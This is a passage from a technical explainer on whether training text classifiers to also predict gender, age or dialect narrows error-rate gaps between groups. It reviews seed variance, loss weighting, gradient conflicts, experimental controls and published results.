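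The results for the other languages are much less certain. The Portuguese test data had only about 57 hateful tweets, fewer than 30 per group on average, so a gap in the share of hateful tweets missed has an interval of about 25 points either way. The reported gender gaps of 2 to 10 points could easily be noise. In Polish, the three classifiers that worked had gender gaps of 27 to 41 points in that share, but all 10,919 Polish tweets came from 86 accounts, and a few prolific accounts could have produced the gaps. Huang and colleagues reported no intervals.

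They also found some of the smallest gaps in a classifier that hardly worked. Their English version of BERT ranked a random hateful tweet above a random harmless one 58% of the time (chance is 50%), and its false positive rates differed by about one percentage point by age and by gender. A classifier can have a small gap because it performs equally badly for every group, so the company should report the error rates alongside the difference between them.

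### Repeating over training seeds

A classifier's results also depend on the random seed, which sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new weights. Two models trained on the same data with different seeds can be equally accurate overall but treat groups quite differently. In *Your fairness may vary* (2021), toxic-text classifiers that differed only in seed had balanced accuracies between 0.79 and 0.80, but their equalized-odds gaps ranged from 0.11 to 0.30.

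*Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* reported fairness differences of up to 12.6% between identical training runs with the same seed. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (Ganesh, Chang and colleagues, 2023) concluded that such high variance makes group-fairness measures unreliable for evaluation.

Amir, van de Meent and Wallace (2021), in *On the Impact of Random Seeds on the Fairness of Clinical Classifiers*, used 1,000 pairs of random seeds to train classifiers on clinical notes from intensive care. The classifiers predicted death in hospital and 25 conditions, such as shock. Among the models whose overall performance was within 0.01 of the best, performance for particular groups varied widely, most of all for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients.

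Much of this variation came from small samples. The test data for the 25 conditions had 3,552 white patients but only 95 Asian patients. Shock affected 7% of all patients, so perhaps seven of the Asian patients had it. When Amir and colleagues reduced every group to the size of the smallest, the results for men and for white patients varied about as much as those for the other groups.

They also tried choosing seeds for fairness, but for most tasks, a seed's gaps on the validation data had little or no correlation with its gaps on the test data. So a company that trains 20 models and keeps the one with the smallest validation gap will mostly have picked a lucky one, and its gap will probably be larger on new posts.

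Random variation also makes it hard to tell whether a demographic head helps. Suppose the gap in error rates between groups varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points. Training one model with the head and one without gives a difference between their gaps with a standard deviation of about 7 points from seed variation alone. Averaging ten runs of each reduces this to 2.2 points, but it doesn't reduce sampling error, because every run is tested on the same posts.

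A prompted language model has no training seed to vary, but its answers change with the examples and wording in the prompt. Junias and colleagues repeated each test 20 times with different examples but the same 19 depressed men and 23 depressed women, so their plus-or-minus figures describe variation between prompts. Sampling error on groups that small is about 25 points either way, so the 7-point gap in GPT-4o-mini's true positive rates could easily be due to chance. The smaller model that they trained detected none of the three depressed Hispanic participants, but that result is compatible with a true detection rate of up to 70%.

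### Why gaps arise, and what a demographic target could change

When a gap survives all this, the company needs to know its cause, because a demographic target can only help with some of them.

One possible cause of unequal error rates is having too few examples of a group's writing. Aguirre and colleagues tested this by starting with the same number of users from each group and then adding more. The classifiers improved for every group, and they kept improving for the smaller groups even after the researchers had run out of users from those groups and were adding only users from others. But with equal numbers, the classifiers still made more errors on people of colour than on white users, so sample size explained only part of the gap. Balancing the larger dataset reduced the gap mainly by making the classifier worse for the groups it had served well. The F1 score fell from 0.84 to 0.69 for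 white women and rose only from 0.45 to 0.48 for men of colour.

Training the model to predict demographics doesn't add any posts labeled for offensiveness. It could help a little if the company has gender labels for many posts that its moderators never judged, because the shared encoder would then see more of the smaller group's writing. Ordinary language-model training on the same posts might help just as much, without using anyone's gender.

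Biased annotation is a harder problem, partly because it can hide a gap in error rates between groups. Suppose a group wrote 1,000 harmless posts, annotators marked 300 of them offensive, and the classifier copies the annotators exactly. Its false positive rate measured against their labels is zero, but it wrongly flags 30% of the group's harmless posts.

Sap and colleagues collected new ratings of 1,351 tweets to test whether information about the author changes annotators' judgments. Annotators said that a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of ratings when they had no such information, 33.1% when they were told the dialect, and 30.1% when they were told the author's likely race. Sap and colleagues also tested a classifier trained on older labels, using 5.4 million tweets from people who had reported their own race. It called tweets by African American authors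 offensive 1.5 times as often as tweets by white authors. These tweets had no offensiveness labels, so the gap shows bias only if neither group's tweets are more toxic on average, an assumption Sap and colleagues state.

Labels can also depend on who the annotators are. When people judged identical comments in *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026), women wanted a comment removed with a probability of 0.33 and men with a probability of 0.30. Asian participants had the highest probability of any racial group, 0.39. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), annotators' race did not affect how they rated posts in AAE, but the findings suggested that people with more racist beliefs could be more likely to label such posts as racist.

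Classifiers also err more often where annotators disagree. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, comments that annotators disagreed on made up a larger share of the false positives than of all non-sexist comments, for every model and test set. On the Moroccan comments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra agreed 83% to 85% of the time with two annotators who called about half of them sexist, but only 73% of the time with one who called 35% sexist. Its false positive rate therefore depends on whose labels count as correct. A demographic head can't correct this and might make it worse, since an encoder that recognises AAE more easily can also copy annotators' habit of marking it offensive more precisely.

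Different base rates (shares of real positives) can produce a gap in error rates even when every label is correct. In the company's test, 30% of men's posts and 10% of women's were offensive. If 80% of the classifier's flags had been correct in both groups, with the true positive rates unchanged, it would have wrongly flagged 60 of men's 700 inoffensive posts (8.6%) and 20 of women's 900 (2.2%). The flags would be equally reliable for both groups, but inoffensive posts by men would be almost four times as likely to be removed.

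*Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) reports a related pattern in clinical data. Its language model, which predicts outcomes from medical records and other evidence, did worse in age groups where bad outcomes were more common. Across the age bands, the share of patients with bad outcomes rose from 26.5% to 59.9%, while the chance that the model ranked a random patient with a bad outcome above a random patient without one fell from 0.93 to 0.87. Base rates may not have caused the drop, since the oldest patients differ from the youngest in many other ways.

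De-Arteaga and colleagues found that a simple word-count classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons from their biographies. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the classifier found, so a recruiter relying on it would see an occupation even more male than it is. Across the 28 occupations, the classifier tended to recognise women better, relative to men, in occupations with a larger share of women (a correlation of 0.85). Deleting first names and words such as "she" and "his" lowered the correlation only to 0.74, and a separate model could still guess gender from the remaining text with 68% accuracy.

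Training a classifier to also predict demographics is a poor way to fix a gap in error rates that comes from base rates. It strengthens the information that lets the classifier treat a surgeon's biography differently because its subject is a woman. Deleting names and pronouns reduced the gaps, and accuracy stayed about the same.

Finally, groups may use different words for the same thing. Sap and colleagues ran pairs of phrases through Perspective, a public toxicity detector from Google's sister company Jigsaw. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%, although speakers of AAE understand both as harmless. Differences in pronoun use can also cause errors. Earlier research had found that depressed people use "I" and "we" more often, but Aguirre and colleagues found no such difference among people of colour in their smaller dataset, or among men of colour in the larger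 one. A classifier that relies on pronouns would miss depression in those groups.

This is the cause that a demographic target could most plausibly address, as Spliethöver and colleagues argued for dialect. But the main task's head learns what "ass" means in African American English (AAE) from the offensiveness labels on AAE posts. If the annotators didn't recognise the dialect, a better encoder will help the classifier reproduce their mistakes.

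## Adding the demographic target to the loss

Suppose the company's engineers decide to try a gender head. They take a pretrained encoder such as BERT and continue training it on the moderated posts, in batches of 32. Each batch passes through the encoder, and each head computes its own loss. An algorithm called backpropagation then computes a gradient for every weight, which measures how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. Each head's own weights affect only one of the losses. The encoder's weights affect both, so they receive

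g = g_main + λ g_demographic

The optimizer then moves every weight a small step against its gradient, and the learning rate sets the size of the step.

Suppose an encoder has only two weights. The first controls how strongly it responds to a topical feature, such as threats of violence, and the second how strongly it responds to a gender-marked feature, such as a turn of phrase that women use more often than men. On one batch, the gradients are g_main = (−0.4, −0.1) and g_demographic = (0, −0.6). A negative gradient means that a larger weight would lower the loss, so the turn of phrase helps a little in predicting offensiveness and a lot in predicting gender. With a learning rate of 1 and λ = 0.5, the second weight changes by −(−0.1 + 0.5 × −0.6) = +0.4.

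| λ | Change in the topical weight | Change in the gender-marked weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| 0 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| −0.5 | +0.4 | −0.2 |

The topical weight changes by the same amount at every λ because it has no effect on the gender loss. The gender-marked weight grows even at λ = 0, so a model without a gender head also picks up some information about gender. At λ = 0.5 it grows four times as fast. At λ = −0.5, which is gradient reversal, it shrinks, even though a larger weight would help the main task. The gradients from the two losses cancel at λ = −1/6. We can't tell from this calculation whether the offensiveness head will use the stronger feature to interpret words correctly or to shift the scores of everyone who writes like a woman.

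### Scaling the loss or only its signal to the encoder

Multiplying the whole gender loss by λ also scales the gradient of the gender head's own weights. Under plain gradient descent with λ = 0.01, the head learns a hundred times more slowly than it would with λ = 1. It may still be close to guessing when the main task has finished training, in which case the encoder would get little useful signal from it.

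The alternative is to train the demographic head on its unscaled loss and scale only the gradient it passes back to the shared layers. The gradient reversal layer from *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* does this with a negative multiplier. With a positive multiplier, the same layer makes predicting gender and age an auxiliary task.

In its image experiments, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) weighted the adversarial loss differently for the encoder and for the head that guessed where each image came from. For the encoder, the strength of the reversal rose from 0 to 1 over training, following 2 / (1 + e^(−10p)) − 1, where p is the share of training completed. It was 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 at the halfway point. This gradual increase limited the effect of the noisy signal early in training. The head kept a fixed weight of 1 so that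 it learned as fast as the main head.

Whether λ scales the whole gender loss or only the gradient that reaches the encoder matters less with Adam, a common optimizer for text encoders. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a constant positive multiplier barely changes how fast the gender head learns. The two methods still differ at λ = 0, where scaling the whole loss leaves the head untrained, while scaling only the encoder's gradient lets the head learn without affecting the rest of the model. The head then works as a probe of how much information about gender the ordinary model carries.

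### Batches, encoders and weights

Joint batches use posts that have both labels, so every step balances the two tasks on the same text. Alternating between tasks lets the company use different posts for each task, for example 50,000 moderated posts and two million others from users whose gender it knows. But the two sets may also differ in other ways. Spliethöver and colleagues found in preliminary tests that using a separate corpus for the dialect task caused problems, so they added dialect labels to their main corpus instead.

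When training alternates between tasks, each task's share of the turns weights its loss, as λ does. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) use this fact for translation models in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* If a model samples examples from each task in proportion to a set of weights, its expected loss is the weighted sum of the task losses. In a strict rotation, the dialect head that Spliethöver and colleagues added to a one-question model got half the turns, and the one they added to a five-question model got a sixth. Their two experiments therefore tested different demographic weights.

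An auxiliary dataset much larger than the main one can also dominate the encoder's training. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025), which studies materials rather than text, reports a network that learned hardness from about 800 examples alongside electrical resistivity. The model explained 83% of the variation in hardness with 1,000 resistivity examples, 87% with 5,000, and only 76% with 25,000. A company with millions of gender labels should limit the share of training steps spent on the gender task.

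The next choice is whether the tasks share the whole encoder. Private components, each trained by only one head, let the gender head store features that the main task doesn't need. But if the gender head's private component is large enough to predict gender on its own, training that head may barely change the shared component, and then the company gains nothing from it. Huang and Paul's classifier has one shared recurrent network, a private one for the main task and another for each demographic attribute. It also applies gradient reversal to the signal from the demographic heads.

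They tested this design by removing one component at a time, for four attributes on each of four datasets. The full model had a higher F1 score than the version without the shared part in 9 of the 16 comparisons and tied it in two. It scored higher than the version without gradient reversal in 13. The largest gains, 1.9 and 1.6 points, were both on tweets, where the test set had only about 980 documents and sampling error is about 2 points either way. On about 71,000 restaurant reviews, gradient reversal added 1.3 points for gender and half a point or less for the other attributes.

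These comparisons also bear on the choice of λ. Huang and Paul gave the demographic loss a weight of 0.1 and the reversal a strength of 0.01. If the two multiply, as they do in the usual implementation, the demographic weight on the shared network was about −0.001, against +0.1 in the version without reversal. In that case, an almost negligible weight usually scored better than a positive one. This is mild evidence against the auxiliary target, though the scores cover all users and don't measure gaps between groups.

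Theory doesn't give the right λ, so engineers try several values, usually spaced by a constant factor. For sentiment classification, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* used nine values between 0.01 and 1, and the selection procedure chose about 0.31 most often. A value that works for one loss may be useless for another. If the age head predicts years and is trained with squared error, a guess that is ten years off gives a loss of 100, while predicting a 50% chance of offensiveness gives a loss of 0.69. Even at λ = 0.1, the age task would dominate. Dividing ages by their standard deviation, or sorting them into bands, avoids this.

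When a model predicts several attributes, each head needs its own loss weight. Huang and Paul first divided one weight equally among gender, age, country and region, and the model did about as well as with a single attribute. They then weighted each attribute by how well a simple classifier could predict it from the text, and the F1 score on tweets rose from 0.887 to 0.901. They concluded that the weighting was critical. However, the new weights add up to 1, while the equal weights add up to the original weight, which was 0.1 in the single-attribute runs. If they kept that value, they also raised the total demographic weight tenfold, and the comparison doesn't show which change improved the score.

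A single head with one output for each combination of gender and age group requires the encoder to learn what is distinctive about how, for example, women over 60 write. Separate heads for gender and age don't require this, but they have more training examples for each output.

To handle missing labels, Huang and Paul kept only documents for which they knew all the attributes, which is simple but discards more data with every attribute added. *FairMT* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) instead sets a task's loss to zero for any example without that task's label, so the example still trains the other heads. With this method, if 8 posts in a batch of 32 have a gender label and engineers divide the summed gender loss by 32 instead of 8, they cut the effective λ to a quarter of its nominal value.

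Spliethöver and colleagues filled in the labels with a dialect classifier they trained on tweets. It recognised 74% of the tweets in AAE, which made up only 2% of the total, and 81% of the others. If AAE were equally rare among 10,000 posts, the classifier would correctly label 148 of the 200 AAE posts but wrongly label 1,862 others as AAE, so only 7% of the posts labelled AAE would be in AAE. The share in their corpus may well have been higher, but a company should do this calculation before it trains a head on guessed labels for a small group.

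### How a second task helps

A second task can help when the main task provides little signal. In Spliethöver and colleagues' work, a one-task model asked whether a post's author belongs to the group under attack answered "no" for every post. Adding the dialect head raised the F1 score for "yes" from 0 to 0.108. Adding heads for the four other questions raised it to 0.235, so the improvement didn't depend on demographic information.

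The second task can also act as regularization, keeping the model from memorizing its training data. An encoder with 110 million weights can memorize 50,000 posts, but weights that only store which posts are offensive do not help predict gender. In some image experiments in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, accuracy on new data fell slightly late in training with the extra head and far more without it. That head used gradient reversal, so even a signal that opposes the auxiliary task can regularize.

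If the gender head only provides regularization, the company can regularize the model without using anyone's gender, for example with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) found in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* that adding up the task losses, with standard regularization, matched or beat much more complicated ways of combining tasks. Their analysis suggests that many of the complicated methods work partly as regularizers.

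### How it hurts

Negative transfer occurs when a model trained on several tasks does worse on one of them than a model trained on that task alone. The usual explanation is that the tasks' gradients conflict, meaning that their dot product is negative and a step that helps one task hurts the other. In the example above, the dot product is (−0.4 × 0) + (−0.1 × −0.6) = +0.06, so the gradients do not conflict.

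Suppose that on another batch the turn of phrase makes the model flag harmless posts, so g_main is (−0.4, +0.1) and the dot product is −0.06. At λ = 0, a small step lowers the main loss in proportion to 0.4² + 0.1² = 0.17. At λ = 0.5, the gender signal reduces this to 0.17 − 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.14, so the model still improves at judging offensiveness, but more slowly. The step makes the main task worse only when λ exceeds 0.17 / 0.06, or about 2.8.

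Researchers have developed many methods to prevent such conflicts. One, called PCGrad, removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. Here it would change g_main from (−0.4, +0.1) to (−0.4, 0). Xin and colleagues tested several of these methods on translation and image tasks and found that, for each one, some choice of fixed weights matched its trade-off between tasks. Most of the methods also compute a separate gradient for each task, which cut the training speed in the translation experiments from about 12 steps a second to about 5. The company would do better to spend the time tuning λ.

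Conflict between the tasks' gradients may not be the main cause of negative transfer. Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, trained models on five sets of image tasks and on GLUE, a collection of text tasks. More conflict went with worse progress on the training data but barely predicted accuracy on new data. The gains and losses from extra tasks appeared early, when the single-task and multi-task models still had the same, fairly high training loss. Negative transfer also occurred in the metal-alloy study, although the gradients for hardness and resistivity were almost exactly perpendicular, with an average cosine of −0.0002.

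*PiKE* (2025) reports that conflicts are common in image models and small language models but rare when training large language models. An engineer who fine-tunes a large model may therefore see no conflict between the gender and offensiveness tasks even if the gender head is harmful, which only error rates on held-out posts can show.

### When fairness on one task worsens another

Companies often use one encoder for several decisions, such as detecting offensiveness and spam. *FairBranch* (Roy, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) defines bias transfer as a task having a larger group gap in a multi-task model than in a model that learns the task alone. The paper attributes this to conflicts between fairness gradients, the gradients of losses that penalise unequal errors between groups. Suppose increasing the weight on a gender-marked feature would narrow the gap in offensiveness detection, with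 a fairness gradient of −0.3, but widen the gap in spam detection, with a gradient of +0.2. The gradients sum to −0.1, so gradient descent increases the weight and the spam gap widens.

Roy and colleagues worked with census tables and photos of celebrities, not text. Compared with separate models on 17 facial attributes, PCGrad raised accuracy by 3.5 points on average but widened the gender gap in the true positive rate by 0.7 points. So a method can prevent negative transfer without preventing bias transfer. Their own method lets similar tasks share layers and removes the opposing part of the fairness gradients within each group of tasks. It kept the average gaps at or slightly below those of separate models, though some facial attributes still got worse. Many of these differences are under a point, and the paper doesn't report how much the averages vary across seeds. *Balancing Fairness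 and Performance in Healthcare AI* (2025) handles several protected attributes at once in a similar way, treating fairness as a set of extra tasks and adjusting their gradients when they conflict.

A plain gender head adds no fairness loss, so training doesn't directly push the model toward fairness. But the head strengthens the same features for every task that shares the encoder, so it could narrow the gender gap in offensiveness detection while widening the one in spam detection. The company therefore has to measure both gaps.

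Hu and colleagues describe another problem. If a method constrains only the shared encoder, each head can still rebuild the bias from the information that remains. They tested this idea on online comments as well as faces. For groups defined by sexual orientation, an ordinary multi-task model had an equalized-odds gap of 14.3 points and an accuracy of 87.1%. Adding a method that separates the shared representation from the protected attribute reduced the gap to 9.9 points and accuracy to 82.8%. *FairMT*, which takes the heads into account, had a gap of 5.5 points and an accuracy of 87.7%. It also changes the fairness loss to penalise only the groups that do worse, so the improvement may not come entirely from how it treats the heads.

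### Controls for a fair comparison

Suppose the model with a gender head has a smaller gap than the company's old classifier. The engineers can't yet credit the gender labels, because they have also added a second loss, changed the training and probably tuned the new model more carefully. They need at least these runs:

| Run | What a comparison with the gender head isolates |
|---|---|
| Gender head in place, λ = 0 | The effect of the head's signal on the encoder |
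| Unrelated auxiliary target, such as whether the post appeared at a weekend | The part that depends on gender and not on having a second task |
| Gender labels shuffled among authors | The part that depends on the labels being true |

The unrelated target matters because almost any second task might help. In the experiments by Spliethöver and colleagues, adding the four other questions, none about dialect, reduced wrong flags on harmless AAE posts more than adding the dialect head did. Without that comparison, a reader could easily credit the dialect head's smaller gain to dialect.

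Shuffling the gender labels leaves the head, the loss and the proportions of men and women unchanged, but removes the link between the label and the writing. The engineers should shuffle by author, so that all of a person's posts still carry the same label. They also need the λ = 0 run, because shuffled labels can make the main task worse. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to classify 25,000 images of clothing and added a second task with another 25,000. The second task improved results on the first when its labels were correct, but randomly permuting them made results worse than training on the first task alone. A gender head could therefore beat the shuffled version and still not improve on the λ = 0 run.

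All the runs should include the same number of main-task steps. If the engineers alternate between tasks and keep the total number of steps fixed, the model with the gender head gets half as many training steps on offensiveness as the model without it.

Unequal tuning can produce a larger false gain than changing the random seed. Xin and colleagues simulated the common practice of trying three learning rates, each ten times the last, and shifted the starting point of the grid. The best result varied six to seven times as much as when they changed only the seed. They also found that published gains for special multi-task methods often vanished once they tuned the simple baseline properly.

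Trying many values of λ raises the same problem. If λ had no effect and the gap varied across runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the smallest gap among ten values of λ would still be almost 8 points below the average. The engineers should try as many configurations of the λ = 0 model, varying the learning rate and amount of regularization. They should choose every setting on validation data and measure the gap on posts that they didn't use to choose settings.

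Each setup needs several seeds. Spliethöver and colleagues used five, and *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* used five at each of 25 gradient scalings on medical images. Five may be too few for a measure as noisy as a group gap. If the engineers scale only the signal to the encoder, the λ = 0 and λ = 0.5 models can start from identical weights and see the same batches in the same order, which may remove some of this noise. Ten seeds each for the gender head and its three controls make 40 training runs, before any tuning.

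## What demographic targets did to accuracy and error gaps in text experiments

Researchers have added demographic prediction heads to classifiers of tweets, reviews, forum posts and reactions to news articles. Most experiments measured only whether the main task improved for all users together. Only a few reported results for each group, which the company needs to judge whether its gap between men and women would shrink.

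### Overall accuracy with gender and age heads

Benton and colleagues worked with 9,611 Twitter users, about half of whom had a mental-health condition or had attempted suicide. Their network had one shared layer and up to ten heads: one for gender, one for suicide attempts, seven for conditions such as depression, and one for whether the user had any condition. They trained it with different sets of heads and measured the AUC, the chance that the model scores a random user with the condition higher than a random user without it.

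| Main task | Alone | With the other conditions | With the other conditions and gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 0.777 | 0.786 | 0.813 |
| Bipolar disorder | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0.752 |
| Depression | 0.749 | 0.772 | 0.769 |
| Suicide attempt | 0.810 | 0.833 | 0.835 |

Adding gender as a prediction target improved results by 0.027 for anxiety, 0.009 for bipolar disorder, and about zero for the other two conditions. Except for anxiety, adding the other conditions as targets helped much more than adding gender.

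Anxiety prediction improved most, which is odd because only 231 of the 2,407 users with anxiety had a gender label, compared with 718 of the 1,208 who had attempted suicide. The effect could still be real, because the shared layer can apply what it learns from one user to another. But Benton and colleagues did not try an unrelated tenth task, which might have helped as much.

They also measured the share of real cases the network caught when it wrongly flagged 10% of the users without the condition, which is closer to what a clinic needs. Training the network to predict gender as well raised this share for six of the nine tasks. These figures cover men and women together, so they don't show whether predicting gender would have narrowed the gaps that Aguirre and colleagues later found in the same data.

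Huang and Paul compared their networks with a plain recurrent network without demographic heads. The scores below are weighted F1, an average of the two classes' F1 scores that gives the larger class more weight.

| | Tweets | Music reviews | Hotel reviews | Restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.869 | 0.776 | 0.842 | 0.875 |
| Gender head, no reversal | 0.874 | 0.842 | 0.852 | 0.868 |
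| Gender head, with reversal | 0.886 | 0.844 | 0.854 | 0.881 |
| Age head, no reversal | 0.882 | 0.841 | 0.852 | 0.878 |
| Age head, with reversal | 0.885 | 0.839 | 0.857 | 0.880 |

The versions without reversal, which use gender and age as auxiliary targets, beat the plain network in seven of eight comparisons and gained more than six points on music reviews. The demographic information probably didn't cause that gain. A country head did almost as well (0.838 without reversal), even though 90% of the reviewers were American. The gender version also scored 0.845 after Huang and Paul removed the shared recurrent network, which left the gender head and the main head sharing only the word embeddings (the vectors that represent each word). Perhaps any second task would have regularized the model, or perhaps the plain network was worse for some unrelated reason. A run with the heads in place and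 λ = 0 would have helped to settle this.

The gains also don't appear where the argument for a demographic head predicts them. For each dataset, Huang and Paul listed the 1,000 words and phrases that best predicted the label in men's texts, and did the same for women's. The two lists shared 64% of their entries for tweets, 89% for music reviews, and 93% for hotel and restaurant reviews. If a gender head helps a model interpret words that men and women use differently, it should help most on tweets. Without reversal, the gain there was half a point. (The lists are noisy with fewer than 10,000 tweets, so the true overlap is probably higher than 64%.)

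Huang and Paul did not report error rates by group, so their experiment shows only how accuracy changed. Their photo-based age labels would have been a poor basis for measuring error gaps between age groups anyway.

### Separate results for men and women, young and old

Few published text experiments put a gender or age head on a modern encoder and then test each group separately. Guda, Garimella and Chhaya (2021), in *EmpathBERT*, did so with 1,860 short reactions to news articles by 403 people whose gender and age they knew. The main task was to predict whether a reaction showed high or low empathy, or in a second experiment high or low distress. They trained BERT on this task alone, then with a gender head, then with a head that predicted whether the writer was under 35. These are the accuracies in percent:

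| | Empathy, men | Empathy, women | Distress, men | Distress, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main task alone | 69.4 | 66.1 | 68.6 | 65.1 |
| With gender head | 66.7 | 62.8 | 70.3 | 64.3 |
| With age head | 66.7 | 60.0 | 67.5 | 62.5 |

The model was already less accurate for women, and each head lowered its accuracy for them further. The gap between men and women on empathy grew from 3.3 points to 3.9 with the gender head and 6.7 with the age head. On distress, it grew from 3.5 points to 6.0 with the gender head and 5.0 with the age head.

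Guda and colleagues also added the same heads to a model trained on empathy and distress together. The gap widened again on both tasks with both heads, so in all eight comparisons the gap widened and women's accuracy fell. They write that gender observably improved results on distress across the test sets. For the model trained on distress alone, accuracy rose for men and slightly overall, but fell for women.

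The dataset is too small to support strong conclusions from any single figure. Even if every reaction had been tested once, each gap would have a margin of error of more than 4 points either way. The eight comparisons are also not independent, because they use the same reactions. Still, if a gender head reliably narrowed gaps, at least some of the comparisons should have shown a narrower gap.

Men and women did seem to express empathy differently in these texts. When Guda and colleagues trained BERT only on women's reactions, it classified women's empathy correctly 64.6% of the time, compared with 60.4% when they trained it only on men's. A gender head should help when such a difference exists, but here it didn't.

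Hung, Lauscher and colleagues (2023), in *Can Demographic Factors Improve Text Classification*, added the demographic head earlier, during pretraining. They continued pretraining mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT, on Trustpilot customer reviews in four languages from five countries. The network had to fill in hidden words while also predicting either the reviewer's gender or age group (under 35 or over 45). They then trained the encoder to classify the sentiment or topic of other reviews.

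They let the network learn the demographic weight. Each task's loss L enters the total as

½ (e^(−η) L + η)

where η is a number that the network learns for that task. For a given L this expression is smallest at η = ln L, and the task's weight is then 1/(2L). The effective λ is therefore the hidden-word loss divided by the demographic loss. If these were 2 and 0.65, λ would be about 3, far above the 0.1 that Huang and Paul used.

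For the important control, Hung and colleagues trained an encoder to fill in hidden words in the same reviews, without demographic labels. They tried two versions of the head that predicts gender or age, one using the review as a whole and the other using each hidden word. The table shows F1 scores in percent, averaged over the five countries.

| | Sentiment, women / men | Topic, women / men | Sentiment, under 35 / over 45 | Topic, under 35 / over 45 |
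|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mBERT | 68.4 / 65.7 | 62.7 / 60.5 | 59.3 / 59.4 | 60.2 / 57.2 |
| Hidden words only | 69.3 / 67.0 | 63.4 / 61.3 | 59.8 / 59.4 | 61.0 / 57.6 |
| Plus head, whole review | 69.5 / 66.8 | 63.2 / 60.9 | 60.1 / 60.3 | 60.9 / 58.1 |
| Plus head, each hidden word | 69.4 / 67.0 | 63.5 / 61.5 | 60.5 / 60.7 | 60.3 / 58.1 |

The demographic heads seem to help compared with the original mBERT, but they changed no score by more than 1.3 points compared with the control. The gap between women and men stayed between 2.0 and 2.7 points in every row. The gap that narrowed most was the age gap for topics, which fell from 3.4 points to 2.2, partly because the under-35s scored lower. Individual countries had as few as 1,200 test reviews per age group, so changes of this size could easily be noise. After further controls for language and subject matter, Hung and colleagues concluded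 that the gains over mBERT did not come from demographic knowledge.

The demographic training did not make gender or age easier to predict. When each encoder was later trained to classify reviewers by gender, all the versions that had seen Trustpilot reviews scored about the same. For age, the encoders with a demographic head scored one to two points lower than the control. This way of adding a demographic target therefore achieved very little, and the experiment can't show what would happen to the gaps if the encoder represented gender more strongly.

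Neither experiment used a large language model. *When Does Demographic Information Help* (2026), a newer paper on demographics and hate speech, supplies demographic information as an input instead of predicting it. It trains a classifier on the text alone, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on that uses demographic information to adjust the prediction. The add-on's training gives more weight to examples where the text classifier is uncertain. Because the text classifier is frozen, the demographic information can't change how the encoder represents the text, whereas an auxiliary target is meant to change that representation.

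### A dialect head and wrongly flagged posts

Spliethöver and colleagues trained each of their models with five random seeds and averaged the results. Here are their false positive rates for offensiveness, converted into wrongly flagged posts per 1,000 harmless ones:

| Model learns | AAE posts | Other posts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness only | 372 | 190 | 182 |
| Offensiveness and dialect | 354 | 193 | 161 |
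| Offensiveness and four other content questions | 331 | 181 | 150 |
| All five questions and dialect | 353 | 189 | 164 |

With the dialect head, the model wrongly flagged 18 fewer of every 1,000 harmless AAE posts, but 3 more of every 1,000 other harmless posts. With the four content questions (whether the offence was intentional, whether the post was lewd, whether it targeted a group, and whether its author belonged to that group), it wrongly flagged 41 fewer per 1,000 AAE posts and 9 fewer per 1,000 others. Adding the dialect head to those questions undid about half of the improvement on AAE posts. Every model still flagged harmless AAE posts almost twice as often as other harmless posts.

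These rates are less precise than they look, because the test data contained only 191 harmless AAE posts. The model trained on offensiveness alone wrongly flagged about 71 of them. That number fell to 68 with the dialect head, 63 with the content questions, and 67 with both. Spliethöver and colleagues report the drop from 71 to 68 as statistically significant, but their test compares five training runs on the same 191 posts. The result suggests that a model retrained with the dialect head would do slightly better on those posts, but it is weak evidence about other posts.

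The results for the other questions are less favourable. The table shows the difference between AAE and other posts, in percentage points, for models trained on a single question, without and with the dialect head.

| Question | False positive gap | True positive gap |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 18.2 → 16.1 | 2.5 → 4.7 |
| Intentional | 18.3 → 18.8 | 3.3 → 4.7 |
| Lewd | 0.3 → 0.7 | 6.9 → 9.0 |
| Targets a group | 17.8 → 13.8 | 2.8 → 7.3 |
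| Author in the targeted group | 0 → 2.0 | 0 → 10.8 |

The dialect head narrowed the false positive gap for two questions and widened it for three. It widened the true positive gap for all five. In the last row, the model without the dialect head had no gap because it answered "no" to every post. For the question of whether a post targets a group, the dialect head reduced the false positive gap by 4 points. The model also found fewer of the real cases in AAE (80.0% instead of 85.9%), so some of the improvement came from the model answering "yes" less often.

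When Spliethöver and colleagues added the dialect head to the model with all five questions, the false positive gap widened for two questions, narrowed for two and stayed the same for one. They conclude that modelling dialect makes the predictions fairer, which their results support for false positives on two questions but not for equalized odds.

The dialect labels add another uncertainty. The same classifier labeled both the dialect head's training data and the test posts. It labeled only 12% of the test posts as AAE, so it must have mislabeled non-AAE posts less often there than on tweets, where the error rate was 19%, but nobody measured the rate on the test posts. It may also have missed a larger share of the real AAE posts than it did on tweets.

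The offensiveness labels may be biased too. Annotators marked 62% of the AAE training posts as offensive and 52% of the others, and part of that difference may come from the dialect bias that Sap and colleagues found.

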